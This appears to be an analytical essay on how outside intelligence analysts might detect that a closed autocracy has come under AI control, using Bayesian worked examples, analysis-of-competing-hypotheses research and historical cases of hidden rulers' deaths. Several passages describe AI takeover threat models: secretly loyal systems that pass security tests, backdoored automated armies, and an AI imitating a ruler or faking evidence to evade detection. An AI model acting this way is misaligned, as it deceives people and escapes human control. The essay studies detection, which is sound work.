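# Detecting from Outside That a Closed Autocracy Has Passed Under AI Control

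## What it would mean for an AI to hold power in a closed state

To detect AI control of a closed autocracy, a foreign government's intelligence analysts would have to tell that power had moved from the human ruler to the state's AI systems. A closed autocracy here means a state ruled by one person or a small group, where outsiders get almost no independent information about how decisions are made. Nobody has identified a state that has passed under AI control, so the evidence on whether outsiders would notice is indirect. It comes from courts that hid a ruler's death, decades of watching North Korea, experiments on machine-generated text and machine decisions, and crisis exercises.

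Suppose the ruler of such a state has not appeared in public for five months. (Iran's supreme leader, for example, has been out of sight since March 2026, though nothing suggests that an AI rules there.) Orders to dismiss ministers, move troops and set the price of grain still go out in the ruler's name, and officials carry them out as promptly as ever. The head of government in a neighbouring country asks an analyst to identify who is issuing them.

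Analysts have four main kinds of evidence. A human source is a person with inside access who passes information to a foreign service. Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Satellite imagery shows buildings, vehicles, power lines and troop movements. Open-source intelligence draws on material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as broadcasts, decrees and trade records. Together, these might establish that an order left the palace on Tuesday and that a regiment moved on Wednesday. They are much worse at showing who rules, because that depends partly on who could have stopped the order but didn't.

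### Who could get an order reversed?

Writers on AI often warn of a "loss of control" without saying what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. On this account, control is always relative to somebody and to some level. For example, a delivery company can control which parcels go out today while the driver controls how the truck takes a corner. The paper also allows that an AI can set the goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

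A test for who controls a state follows fairly directly from Chin and colleagues' definition, though they do not offer one themselves. The test is to take an order, such as the closure of the northern border, and identify who could get it reversed and whose change of mind would change the policy behind it. The person or system that meets both conditions has real control, which is the power to set the state's ends and to have its orders reversed, regardless of title. Someone who holds the office of ruler but cannot change what the state does is a figurehead.

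The test of whether someone could reverse an order has to assume the means that people really have. A technician who stands next to the main power switch could, in a sense, stop anything the computers do. But he can't reverse an order to the border troops if guards would shoot him before he reached the switch, or if the troops would carry out the order anyway.

An AI might do four quite different jobs in such a government, and the test gives different results for them.

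An AI might act as the ruler's adviser. Suppose it recommends closing the border and the ruler agrees, as he has with its last two hundred recommendations. He is still in control if the border would open the day he ordered it. His record of agreement doesn't show whether he is in control, because it would look the same whether he trusted a good adviser or his orders no longer had any effect.

The AI might filter what the ruler reads. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and say AI can damage the sensing part when it replaces human ways of finding things out. If the ruler reads only machine summaries, and they leave out the food shortages in the border towns, he will see no reason to reopen the border. Strictly speaking, he still passes the test, because he could reverse the order closing the border if he wanted to. But he has less power than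 he appears to, and he could easily lose it. If the same system also carries his instructions, a countermand may never reach the border posts, and he would then be a figurehead, possibly without knowing it.

An AI could carry out a closed state's orders, and even operate every gate on its frontier, without holding power, so long as it would still stop if some human ordered it to. Whether it holds power becomes harder to judge if the only person with the authority to give that order dies.

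Finally, the AI might set the state's goals. A ruler could hand trade policy to an AI and promise to follow whatever it chose. He has only delegated the job until he can no longer take it back, at which point he has lost it. The amount of work an AI does is a poor guide to whether it holds power. An AI might write every decree in a state that its ruler still firmly controls, while another state might lose command of its army to an AI that does little else.

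A state is under AI control when AI systems direct it and no human can countermand them. Real cases would probably be less clear-cut. Chin and colleagues stress that control is not binary, and a general might be able to recall his own division but not reopen the border, or be able to reopen it only by mutiny. An analyst would do better to ask separately whether AI controls the army, the budget and the succession than to ask once about the whole state.

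### Five explanations

Go back to the ruler whom nobody has seen for five months. At least five accounts of who sends the orders would fit:

1. The ruler commands and uses AI. He is ill, frightened or merely reclusive, and machines help with the paperwork.
2. A human circle rules in his name. Relatives, generals or secretaries decide, and he signs or is dead.
3. The AI's operators rule through it. The people who maintain and instruct the systems have become the government.
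4. The AI carries out standing orders that nobody can now change. The ruler set them, and the authority to revise them died or lapsed with him.
5. The AI pursues ends that no human set or can revise.

Only the last two cases are AI control. The case of the standing orders is one of them, even though a human chose the ends, because nobody can now change them. A will also lets a dead man direct what happens, but it has executors, and courts can vary it. Chin and colleagues list the inability to re-set goals among the ways of losing control, and they argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Including the case also makes practical sense, because a foreign government that wanted the border reopened would have nobody to persuade, bribe or threaten.

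Rule by the AI's operators differs from rule by the AI itself because people can still countermand the machine. It is an unusual kind of coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state, describes three ways in which advanced AI would help. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only them. The heads of an AI project could build in secret loyalties, so that a system passes its security tests and later acts for its makers. Or a few people could have exclusive use of systems that surpass human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Secret loyalties are the most relevant to a closed state, because the ruler would believe that he controlled the systems, and so would everyone who took orders from them.

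Forethought also raises the possibility that the plotters are wrong about whom the AI serves. People might carry out a coup with systems that only appear to share their aims, and the coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. The operators might not discover this until the systems failed to follow a command, so there could be a period when nobody inside the state knew that humans had lost control. During that period, a foreign intelligence service's best human source, among the operators, could honestly but wrongly report that people were in charge.

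Holding power in a closed state requires somebody or something to enforce orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If AI did this work, they would not need that coalition. An automated army would also bring a new weakness, since somebody could take it over through a backdoor, instructions planted by an insider, or hacking.

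An AI could therefore come to hold power in a state in one of two ways. The first is that machines might do the policing and fighting. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios needed AI much more advanced than the systems of that time, and the military version also needs a state that has put such systems in charge of its weapons. The second is that human officers might obey because they believe the orders come from the ruler. This needs no robots, but it does require deceiving people who knew him. That is hard to sustain, although courtiers have managed to hide a king's death for a while.

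### Is a dictatorship easier to capture?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, that dictators are especially vulnerable to AI. He treats political systems as networks for moving information. In a dictatorship, all information is supposed to flow to one hub and all orders come from it, so someone who wants to capture the state has only one target, the dictator. In Harari's words, "whoever controls that person controls the empire". In a democracy, companies, courts, associations and local bodies make most decisions without asking the centre.

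Harari also argues that autocrats tend to be paranoid, and that paranoid people are easy to manipulate, as eunuchs, concubines and counsellors have long found. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, he says, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI adviser would be another subordinate, and a very able one. By contrast, Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* notes that dispersed decision-making makes it harder for an AI to gain pervasive control.

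The structural half of this argument seems to me-too easily to survive without the psychological half.

 A calm dictator who took all his information from one system would be about as exposed as a paranoid one.

An AI's gains from taking control would be limited, though. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that officials under a dictatorship falsify their reports to superiors. They under-report unrest when the leader demands stability and inflate threats when he demands vigilance. An AI at the centre of the state would receive those same reports. Harari himself expects that a centralised state under AI would sooner or later make terrible mistakes, with no mechanism to correct them.

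barcelona.cat's *Nexus*, another review of the book, objects that Harari gives AI an agency and intent it does not possess. This objection would count against a scenario in which an AI pursues its own ends, but not against the case of the standing orders, where the system needs no intentions and only has to keep running after everyone with the authority to change its instructions has gone.

A better reply is that if autocrats fear able subordinates above all, as Harari's own history suggests, they will guard against an able AI too. They play rivals off against each other, keep several security services and delegate grudgingly, and an AI gives them further reasons for caution. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states govern by threatening people and inspiring loyalty, and that neither works on software. Nobody can jail an AI agent or frighten it into a confession,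 and its loyalty is only simulated. Harari would agree with much of this, since he advises dictators not to rush to embrace AI. China already requires human review of politically sensitive functions in generative AI services, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

Such precautions depend on human checking, which is slow. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a trade-off in automated surveillance. If people must verify every alert, the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive, so there is constant pressure to check less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six AI systems under governments ranging from the United States to China, found that weak compliance by users nullified the intended human oversight. The reply is therefore fairly convincing against the case of a ruler who knowingly hands over his authority, but less so against that of a ruler who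 keeps every formal power and gradually stops reading anything except the summary.

### What governments already hand to AI

Ordinary government use of AI makes a transfer of power to AI harder to spot, though it is not itself such a transfer. The Chinese record is unusually informative because the state regulates the systems' settings as well as their results. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required major platforms whose recommendation systems can sway public opinion to file details and self-assessments in a national registry. The platforms must update these filings when the systems change. In August 2022 the regulator published a first batch of filings, from firms including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

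Other uses reach further into administration. During the pandemic, China's Health Code gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. Iran installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the dress code. In the United States, a senior executive of the software company Palantir said in 2021 that the company aimed to become the government's central operating system (cited in Veitch), though a supplier's ambition doesn't show how much the government has delegated.

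These systems mostly sort people and content, determining who may board a train, which posts stay up, and whom the police scrutinize more closely. Their use is little evidence of how far governments have delegated the drafting of laws and speeches, or decisions at the top. A closed autocracy, almost by definition, discloses next to nothing about either. As of late 2026, there is no sound public basis for estimating what share of such a state's paperwork AI already writes, so analysts have no baseline for judging whether the present share is abnormal.

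An observation indicates AI control only if it is more likely under AI control than under some rival explanation. An outside analyst might find that the missing ruler's decrees read like machine text, that his foreign ministry answers notes at four in the morning, and that the state has bought a great deal of computing. All of this could also be true under a healthy ruler with a well-equipped office. When a government uses AI heavily for routine work, many candidate indicators are likely under all five explanations.

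Erratic policy is also an unreliable sign of AI control. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for flagging dangerous people must either catch too many innocents or miss too many threats, and that regimes swing between the two. China enforced its zero-covid controls rigidly for nearly three years and then, on 7 December 2022, after protests in several cities, announced the most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. An outsider who didn't know about the protests might have suspected a change of leadership, although the same leaders were still in charge.

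The Health Code also provided a small example of people ruling through a machine. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest over a banking scandal, their codes turned red. Local officials had reportedly switched the codes remotely, but the depositors saw an automated health warning on their phones.

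## How much an outside observer can infer from an indicator

Much of what outsiders see of a closed autocracy, like the red codes in Henan, looks the same whoever is behind it. Analysts can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to measure how much this ambiguity weakens a particular indicator.

### The likelihood ratio

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes trials of the rule at the CIA, where he was an analyst. He uses its odds form:

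R = P × L

P is the odds on one hypothesis against another before the new evidence, and R is the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis as under the second. Zlotnick's example is a report that foreign troops are moving to a border. If an analyst thinks such a report is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, L is 2, and odds of 1 to 10 on war become 2 to 10. Even an alarming report leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely either way, because L is then 1.

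An analyst who uses the rule judges how likely the troop movement would be if war were coming and how likely it would be if war weren't coming, rather than asking whether the movement means war. Zlotnick thought this spared analysts from defending their old opinions about war. The rule also combines the evidence by arithmetic, and some psychologists had found that people judge single items of evidence better than they combine them.

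Most single reports change the odds very little. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a mid-1970s CIA project in which analysts regularly rated the evidence on whether fighting would break out in the Middle East. In one of its illustrations, an analyst sees a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major attack on Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst sees a 99% chance that the minister would say this if Israel were planning an attack, and an 80% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio L is therefore about 1.24, which raises the probability that Israel is planning an attack from 10% to 12%.

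### A worked example

This example returns to the ruler whom nobody has seen for five months, and all its numbers are invented. An analyst starts with a probability for each of the five explanations, then makes three observations: the ruler communicates only in writing, the texts look machine-drafted, and fewer officials than before take part in decisions. The middle columns show how probable she thinks each observation would be if the explanation in that row were true.

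| Who rules | Before | Only written messages | Texts look machine-drafted | Fewer officials take part | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler, using AI | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 39.6% |
| A human circle | 27% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 27.5% |
| The AI's operators | 1.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 16.5% |
| Nobody: the AI follows standing orders | 1.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 11.0% |
| The AI, for its own ends | 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.5% |

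To get the last column, she first multiplies the numbers in each row. For the ruler this gives 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0175, and for the standing orders 0.010 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.00486. The five products add up to 0.04423, and she divides each by that total so that the probabilities again sum to 100%. The odds form gives the same answer for any pair of rows. The odds on standing orders against the ruler start at 1 to 70. The likelihood ratios are 1.8, 1.8 and 6, which multiply to about 19.4, so the odds end at 19.4 to 70, or roughly 1 to 3.6.

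Three fairly unremarkable observations have raised the probability of AI control (the last two rows combined) from 1.5% to about 16.5%, an elevenfold increase. The ruler himself is still the most likely person to be in charge, and the probability that some human is in charge is about five in six.

The written messages raise the probability of AI control only to 2.2%, and the machine prose raises it to 3.8%, so nearly all of the rise comes from the shrinking number of officials. That is also the hardest of the three observations for an outsider to make, and its effect depends heavily on the analyst's guesses. If she thought a ruler or a human circle would cut officials out 30% of the time instead of 10%, the final probability would be 7%.

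The odds among the last three rows (the operators, the standing orders and the AI with its own ends) stay at 3 to 2 to 1, because each observation is equally likely under all three. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't change these odds. Even if it ruled out the ruler and the human circle, AI control would account for only three of the remaining six parts, so its probability could never exceed 50%.

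In a real case, the numbers in the table would be hard to estimate. Schweitzer mentions that photo interpreters used the same method to identify military units. A group of ten tanks might have a 90% chance of appearing with a motorized rifle battalion and a 10% chance with infantry. Analysts first guessed such figures and later supplemented them with a study of known units. Nobody can do such a study for AI-ruled states, since none are known. The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the analyst had given each of the last three explanations a tenth of the probability in the table, the same observations would have raised the probability of AI control to only about 2.3%.

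Schweitzer adds that the method needs a fairly rich flow of data and mutually exclusive hypotheses. A closed autocracy provides little data, and an AI that commanded the army but not the budget would not fit any one hypothesis. The 16.5% figure is therefore useful for checking whether an analyst's conclusion follows from her own assumptions, but reporting it to a minister as a measurement would be a mistake.

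Schweitzer warns against ever starting from a probability of zero, though, because no later evidence can raise it. An analyst who finds the idea of AI rule absurd should enter a very small number instead.

### Indicators that overlap

The calculation treats the three observations as independent under each explanation. This means, for example, that if the ruler is in command, learning that he communicates only in writing does not make machine-drafted texts more likely. That is doubtful, because a ruler who has stopped appearing may well have handed his correspondence to an office that drafts by machine. Anyone who knew about the written messages should then already have expected machine-drafted texts. If the second observation adds nothing to the first, the analyst should leave it out, which lowers the probability of AI control from 16.5% to about 10.7%.

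Zlotnick traces this sort of dependence to catch-all hypotheses, which cover several different situations. Suppose a large country threatens a small one and then moves troops to the border. "No invasion" might mean either that the large country is applying heavy pressure or that it is doing little. By the time the troops move, the earlier threats have nearly ruled out the second possibility, and a country applying heavy pressure would move troops even if it did not plan to invade. The report of troop movements therefore has an L of about 1, although it looks like an obvious warning after an invasion.

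"The ruler commands and uses AI" also covers more than one kind of ruler. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds. A sociable ruler has a 10% chance of sending only written messages and a 10% chance of using machine drafts, while for a recluse both chances are 90%. These average to the 0.5 and 0.5 in the table. But if the analyst sees only written messages, the ruler is probably the recluse, and the chance of machine-drafted texts under this explanation rises from 50% to 82%. With that one correction, the probability of AI control is about 13%.

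The CIA project handled overlap crudely, by asking any analyst who thought two items overlapped to rate only one of them. That depends on noticing the overlap, which is harder than it sounds. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) mentions an earlier experiment in which people using a structured technique tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. They did so even more when the experimenters made the redundancy more obvious. Reports from a closed state may also overlap because they share a source. For example, three émigrés who report that the ministers no longer meet may all have heard it from the same person.

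Evidence also goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even if an analyst trusted these assurances, they were evidence only of policy at the time, since governments change their minds. A foreign visitor's conversation with the ruler in March is likewise weak evidence about who is giving orders in September. Schweitzer's group dealt with this by dropping old ratings and recalculating from a fixed span of recent evidence.

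### When there is nothing to observe

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations, so that every likelihood ratio between them is 1. In the worked example, the operator and AI explanations are equivalent only for the three observations the analyst had. Someone inside the computing centre might quickly distinguish them by finding out whether the systems still obey an operator's order to stop.

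An AI that imitated the ruler well would pose a worse problem. Suppose it had read everything he ever wrote, and it dismissed the same ministers and sent the same congratulations as he would have. Watching more closely or for longer wouldn't change a foreign analyst's estimate of the probability that an AI was in control, because she would be just as likely to see these actions if the ruler were still in charge.

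Even without any deception, a state that followed a dead ruler's standing orders would behave as he would have, at least for a time, if those orders matched his wishes. Its behavior would differ from his when something happened that he had not foreseen. For example, a living ruler might respond to a failed harvest by reopening the border, while the standing orders kept it closed. Even then, because dictators are often stubborn, an outsider would need to know the ruler well to be confident that he would have reopened it.

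An outside observer can't tell whether humans still have the power to reverse an order if no one tries to use it. She therefore needs a source inside who may have seen someone try, or she has to create a situation in which a human in command and a machine would respond differently. Otherwise she has to hope that the AI imitates a human in command imperfectly. That is quite likely in practice, but she can't count on it, and she couldn't know how many good imitations she had missed.

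### When the evidence may be fake

A state that wanted to hide a change of ruler would try to produce whatever foreign analysts look for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they rely on telephone calls between the ruler and foreign heads of government. They think there is a 90% chance of such a call in a given month if he is in command and a 10% chance under AI control, so a call is nine times as likely if he is in command. Now suppose an AI-run state can fake a convincing call in half of the months when there would otherwise have been none. The chance of a call under AI control rises to 55%, and a call is then only about 1.6 times as likely if he is in command. Genuine calls become weaker evidence too, because analysts can't tell which ones are genuine.

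An indicator stays useful only if it is hard to fake, and in particular if faking it is much harder than producing it honestly. A written decree fails this test because it is easy to produce either way. A living ruler could spend a day with a foreign doctor who had treated him before, giving up some time and perhaps some dignity, but a state whose ruler was dead could hardly arrange this. The doctor could confirm that the ruler was alive and lucid, but not whether the border troops would obey him.

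In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA analyst Richards Heuer separates hypotheses that evidence has disproved from those that are merely unproven. He puts deception among the unproven, because analysts shouldn't expect to find signs of it readily if a government has planned and carried it out well. He advises them to keep the possibility open at least until a systematic search has found nothing.

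Taken too far, this advice would make every suspicion permanent. By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing should reassure the analyst a little, and more if the search was more likely to expose a deception. If it would have exposed one 40% of the time and would never have raised a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds of deception by 0.6.

Fabricated evidence can also suggest a takeover that hasn't happened. Karvetski and Mandel cite the informant code-named Curveball, whose fabricated account of an Iraqi biological weapons programme supplied significant evidence for the 2003 invasion. Exiles or a hostile neighbour might have similar reasons to report falsely that an AI had taken over.

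But analysts can also be too sceptical. Zlotnick notes that an analyst's view of whether a report is accurate depends on what she already believes. In 1962, Cuban refugees claimed to have seen objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana, and an analyst might have doubted them largely because he doubted that Moscow would do anything so foolish. An official who defected and said that nobody was in charge of the computers would probably be doubted for the same reason. If an analyst thinks AI control is unlikely, her starting probability already reflects that, so she counts the same doubt twice if she also rates the witness as less reliable because his story is unlikely.

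### Does a structured method help?

Heuer proposed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. He argued that most of the evidence for a favourite explanation also fits its rivals. The method has eight steps. Analysts list every reasonable hypothesis, ideally in a group with different backgrounds, and then list the evidence, including things they would expect to see but haven't. They make a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. They delete items that don't help distinguish between hypotheses, then try to disprove each hypothesis. Finally, they check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and say what future events would change their minds.

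The instruction to look for missing evidence would help in the case of the vanished ruler. If a circle of relatives and generals had replaced him, they would probably quarrel over jobs and money, and a few generals might be dismissed. Five months without such signs would count slightly against that explanation, but an analyst who worked only from incoming reports might never consider their absence, because people rarely report that nothing happened.

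However, ACH handles the worked example rather badly. Analysts are now usually taught to count only the marks for inconsistency and to treat the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely. Nothing in the table is inconsistent with the last three explanations, while the shrinking number of officials counts against the ruler and the human circle. ACH would therefore rank the operators and the AI joint first, whereas Bayes' rule still favours the ruler because of the starting probabilities. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, object that nothing in ACH ensures that analysts take these probabilities into account. Heuer did tell analysts to list their own background assumptions as evidence, and to overrule the matrix if they disagreed with it, so a careful user could repair the result, but only by relying on the judgement that the matrix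 is supposed to discipline.

The experimental evidence for ACH is weak, though a January 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that it had a significant advantage over less formal approaches (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Mandel and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into a group that had just trained in ACH and had to use it, and a group that could work however it liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him.

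The average error in the analysts' probabilities was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 0.33. The ACH group did much better at rating which facts were useful, but this didn't make their final answers more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1, and then averaging across all 50 analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

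To address the objection that real analysts never receive exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer material, such as background checks that made something "likely" and informants of varying reliability. ACH still brought no advantage, although the participants were members of the public, not professionals. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested ACH on 159 people with training in legal psychology, who acted as expert witnesses for one side or for the court. It did not significantly reduce the tendency to pick evidence that suited the side that had hired them. The comparison group was already following German practice, which also requires experts to test alternative hypotheses, so the study tested ACH's matrix more than the general idea of considering alternatives.

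The layout may even be part of the problem. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports an experiment with 161 people at a British university. Of those who saw an ACH-style matrix, 62% chose the answer that only confirming evidence supported, compared with 39% of those who saw the hypotheses listed down the side. In a second study, about two-thirds of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, even though they saw the ACH layout and the researchers had assumed no training in the method.

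These results are a good reason not to take a final ranking from ACH, but they are less damaging to its first step, listing the hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues told their analysts about the four tribes, and Karvetski and Mandel supplied both of their hypotheses, so neither experiment could show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Lee, Kang and Shin, in *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, found that investigators' techniques improved the performance of ten AI language models on murder mysteries, and that setting out the hypotheses was an especially important stage. But murder mysteries come with a list of suspects. A team studying a closed autocracy has no such list, and if it had never considered that standing orders might stay in force after the death of the person who issued them, it would not find that explanation in the evidence.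 It therefore seems sensible to use ACH to list the hypotheses, then have several analysts estimate the probabilities separately and average their estimates.

### How sure does a government need to be?

A government doesn't have to be certain that an AI is in control before it responds. How sure it should be depends on what it would cost to be wrong. Let p be the probability of AI control. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the government responds although humans are in command, and let M be the cost of a miss, in which it fails to respond to an AI that really is in control. If it responds, its expected cost from error is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. It should respond when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

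p > F / (F + M)

Some responses are inexpensive, such as hiring more linguists and asking allies what they have seen. If a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, such a response is justified once the probability of AI control exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The analyst in the worked example would have been below that threshold after two observations, at 3.8%, and well above it after the third.

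Withdrawing most of an embassy's staff would be a more serious step. If a miss were 7 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for doing it would be 12.5%. The decision would then depend on whether the evidence overlaps, since the government should withdraw staff at 16.5% but not at 10.7%.

An air strike on the state's computing centres might start a war with a country whose ruler was merely ill, and it might achieve little if the AI had copies elsewhere. If a false alarm would be four times as harmful as missing a real takeover, a strike is justified only when the probability of AI control is above 80%.

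M must include only the loss that the response would prevent, which is easy to forget when the danger is frightening. A government that entered the whole harm from a rogue AI with an army would get a tiny threshold for almost any response, including a strike that would leave the army intact. F is easy to underestimate. At a probability of 16.5%, about five alarms in six would be false, and Zlotnick worried about warning systems that cry wolf. If ministers stop listening after the third false alarm, F should include the resulting harm.

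No amount of evidence like that in the worked example could justify the air strike, because such evidence can't raise the probability of AI control above 50%. To reach 80%, the analyst would need evidence that distinguishes control by the AI from control by its operators.

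## Rulers whose death or incapacity was hidden

People have often governed in place of a ruler who was dead or too ill to decide anything. These cases give some evidence about how long outsiders can keep believing that the ruler is still in charge, and about what reveals the secret. In the five cases in this table, the concealment lasted from a few days to more than two years.

| Ruler | How long the secret lasted | Who decided meanwhile | What kept up appearances | What foreign governments believed | What ended it |
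|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin Shi Huang, first emperor of China, died 210 BC | About two months | The chancellor, Li Si, and a palace official, Zhao Gao | Meals and reports still went to his closed carriage | No record | The party reached the capital and enthroned his son Huhai |
| Suleiman I, Ottoman sultan, died 6 September 1566 | Three to seven weeks, depending on the account | The grand vizier, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha | Orders and victory bulletins in his name | Poorly documented | His heir, Selim, arrived to take power |
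| António Salazar, prime minister of Portugal, lost office September 1968 | About 22 months, from Salazar himself | His successor, Marcelo Caetano | Visitors who reportedly treated him as prime minister | They knew that Caetano governed | Salazar died in July 1970 |
| Mullah Omar, leader of the Taliban, died 23 April 2013 | About 27 months | His deputy, Akhtar Mansour | Written statements, after years of seclusion | Many officials had doubts but treated him as possibly alive | A splinter group's post, then talk among senior Taliban |
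| Islam Karimov, president of Uzbekistan, died 2 September 2016 (official date) | Hours, or up to about four days | Senior officials | News that he was in hospital, and a holiday message read on television | Some learned of the death before the announcement | Leaks, his absence from a national holiday, and the need for a successor |

### Waiting for an heir

Qin Shi Huang died on a tour of the provinces, far from his capital. According to Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, only Huhai, Li Si, Zhao Gao and five or six eunuchs knew of the death. He says officials brought their business to the closed carriage as usual, where a eunuch inside approved it, and carts of fish covered the smell of the body. Modern historians doubt some of what Sima Qian wrote about this emperor.

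The conspirators also forged an edict ordering the emperor's eldest son, Fusu, to kill himself. The general Meng Tian, who was with Fusu, suspected a trick and urged him to ask for confirmation. Fusu obeyed the edict because he thought a son could not question his father's command. He had a reason to check and the means to do so, but in a court like that one, asking for proof was close to disobedience.

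Sultan Suleiman died in camp at the siege of Szigetvár, in Hungary, two days before the fortress fell. His vizier, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, hid the death to hold the army together until Selim could take over, and sent out orders as though the sultan were merely unwell. Selim was Suleiman's only surviving son, so the vizier was not choosing an heir. One of the main accounts is by the vizier's own secretary, Feridun Ahmed Bey, who wrote it within about three years and was close to the events but hardly neutral.

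In both cases the people who hid the death meant to announce it once the heir was in place. How long they hid it therefore depended mostly on how long it took to travel across an empire, and we can infer little from it about how long a determined court could have kept the secret.

Uzbekistan's officials had much less opportunity to hide President Karimov's condition, because he went into hospital in late August 2016, just before the 25th anniversary of independence on 1 September, when people expected to see him. The government admitted that he was ill, and a television presenter read out his holiday message. Exile media were already reporting his death, and Turkey's prime minister offered condolences hours before the Uzbek government confirmed it. The constitution gave the interim presidency to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took it instead. A few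 days' delay would have helped senior officials agree on this, but it is only a guess that they used it that way.

Salazar's loss of power was apparently hidden from him rather than from the public. After he fell gravely ill, Portugal's president publicly replaced him, so neither the Portuguese nor any foreign government had much doubt about who held office. Salazar partly recovered and reportedly went on meeting ministers in the belief that he still governed.

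### Mullah Omar

Mullah Muhammad Omar led the Taliban, which ruled most of Afghanistan until the American invasion of 2001 and then fought the government that replaced it. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the Taliban issued statements in his name until July 2015, more than two years after his death, and admitted the cover-up on 31 August of that year.

Dam's *The Secret Life of Mullah Omar* gives the fullest account of how the Taliban leader lived and died. Dam, a Dutch journalist, interviewed his bodyguard, Jabbar Omari, and dozens of Taliban leaders and officials. In December 2001 Omar signed a letter handing the leadership to his defence minister, then hid in the southern province of Zabul for the rest of his life. He refused to make telephone calls. A messenger visited every three to seven months. The bodyguard said the messenger came only when the leadership council in Quetta, Pakistan,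 had a problem it could not solve. Omar never sent for him. The council therefore chose which questions reached its leader, and everyone else depended on the messenger for the answers.

Omar may have lost control of the Taliban long before he died, if control belongs to whoever can get an order reversed. In 2007 a commander beheaded two prisoners whom Omar wanted released, though Omar's message may never have reached him. But when the Taliban's council could not agree on whether to open an office in Qatar for talks with the United States, Omar reportedly told the messenger that he was in favour.

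An internal American military log released by WikiLeaks described Omar telephoning a Taliban governor about handing out weapons and meeting Osama bin Laden once a month. Dam concludes that none of this happened, and that Omar lived for years about three miles from an American base. Analysts who attributed orders to Omar that he had not given while he was alive were badly placed to notice when he died.

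Mullah Omar's death changed almost nothing that an outsider could see. He had not appeared in public or released a recording since he went into hiding in 2001, so the absence of both after April 2013 was about as likely whether he was alive or dead. The likelihood ratio was near 1 because of habits he had kept for years before he died, though such a ratio usually results from skilful deception or poor access.

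On the night Omar died, the bodyguard and two helpers buried him. The bodyguard filmed the burial, then fetched Omar's son Yaqub and half-brother Abdul Manan from Quetta. Yaqub insisted on opening the grave to see for himself. Omar had left no will and named no successor. His deputy, Akhtar Mansour, who already ran the movement day to day, called ten senior Taliban together. After hours of discussion, four religious scholars decided that Mansour should carry on and that nobody should announce the death. Some of those present objected. Manan at first withheld his pledge to Mansour and asked what position his family would have. He gave in under pressure, and a scholar promised him a suitable post. The scholars then swore to keep silent until the situation was normal.

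The Diplomat's *Here’s What the Taliban Wants You to Know About Their New Leader* (2015) quotes the Taliban's explanation for the concealment from an official biography of Mansour. The Taliban regarded 2013 as the last year of a trial of strength with the foreign armies, which had said they would stop operations by the end of 2014. Dam adds that the scholars feared the news would demoralise the fighters.

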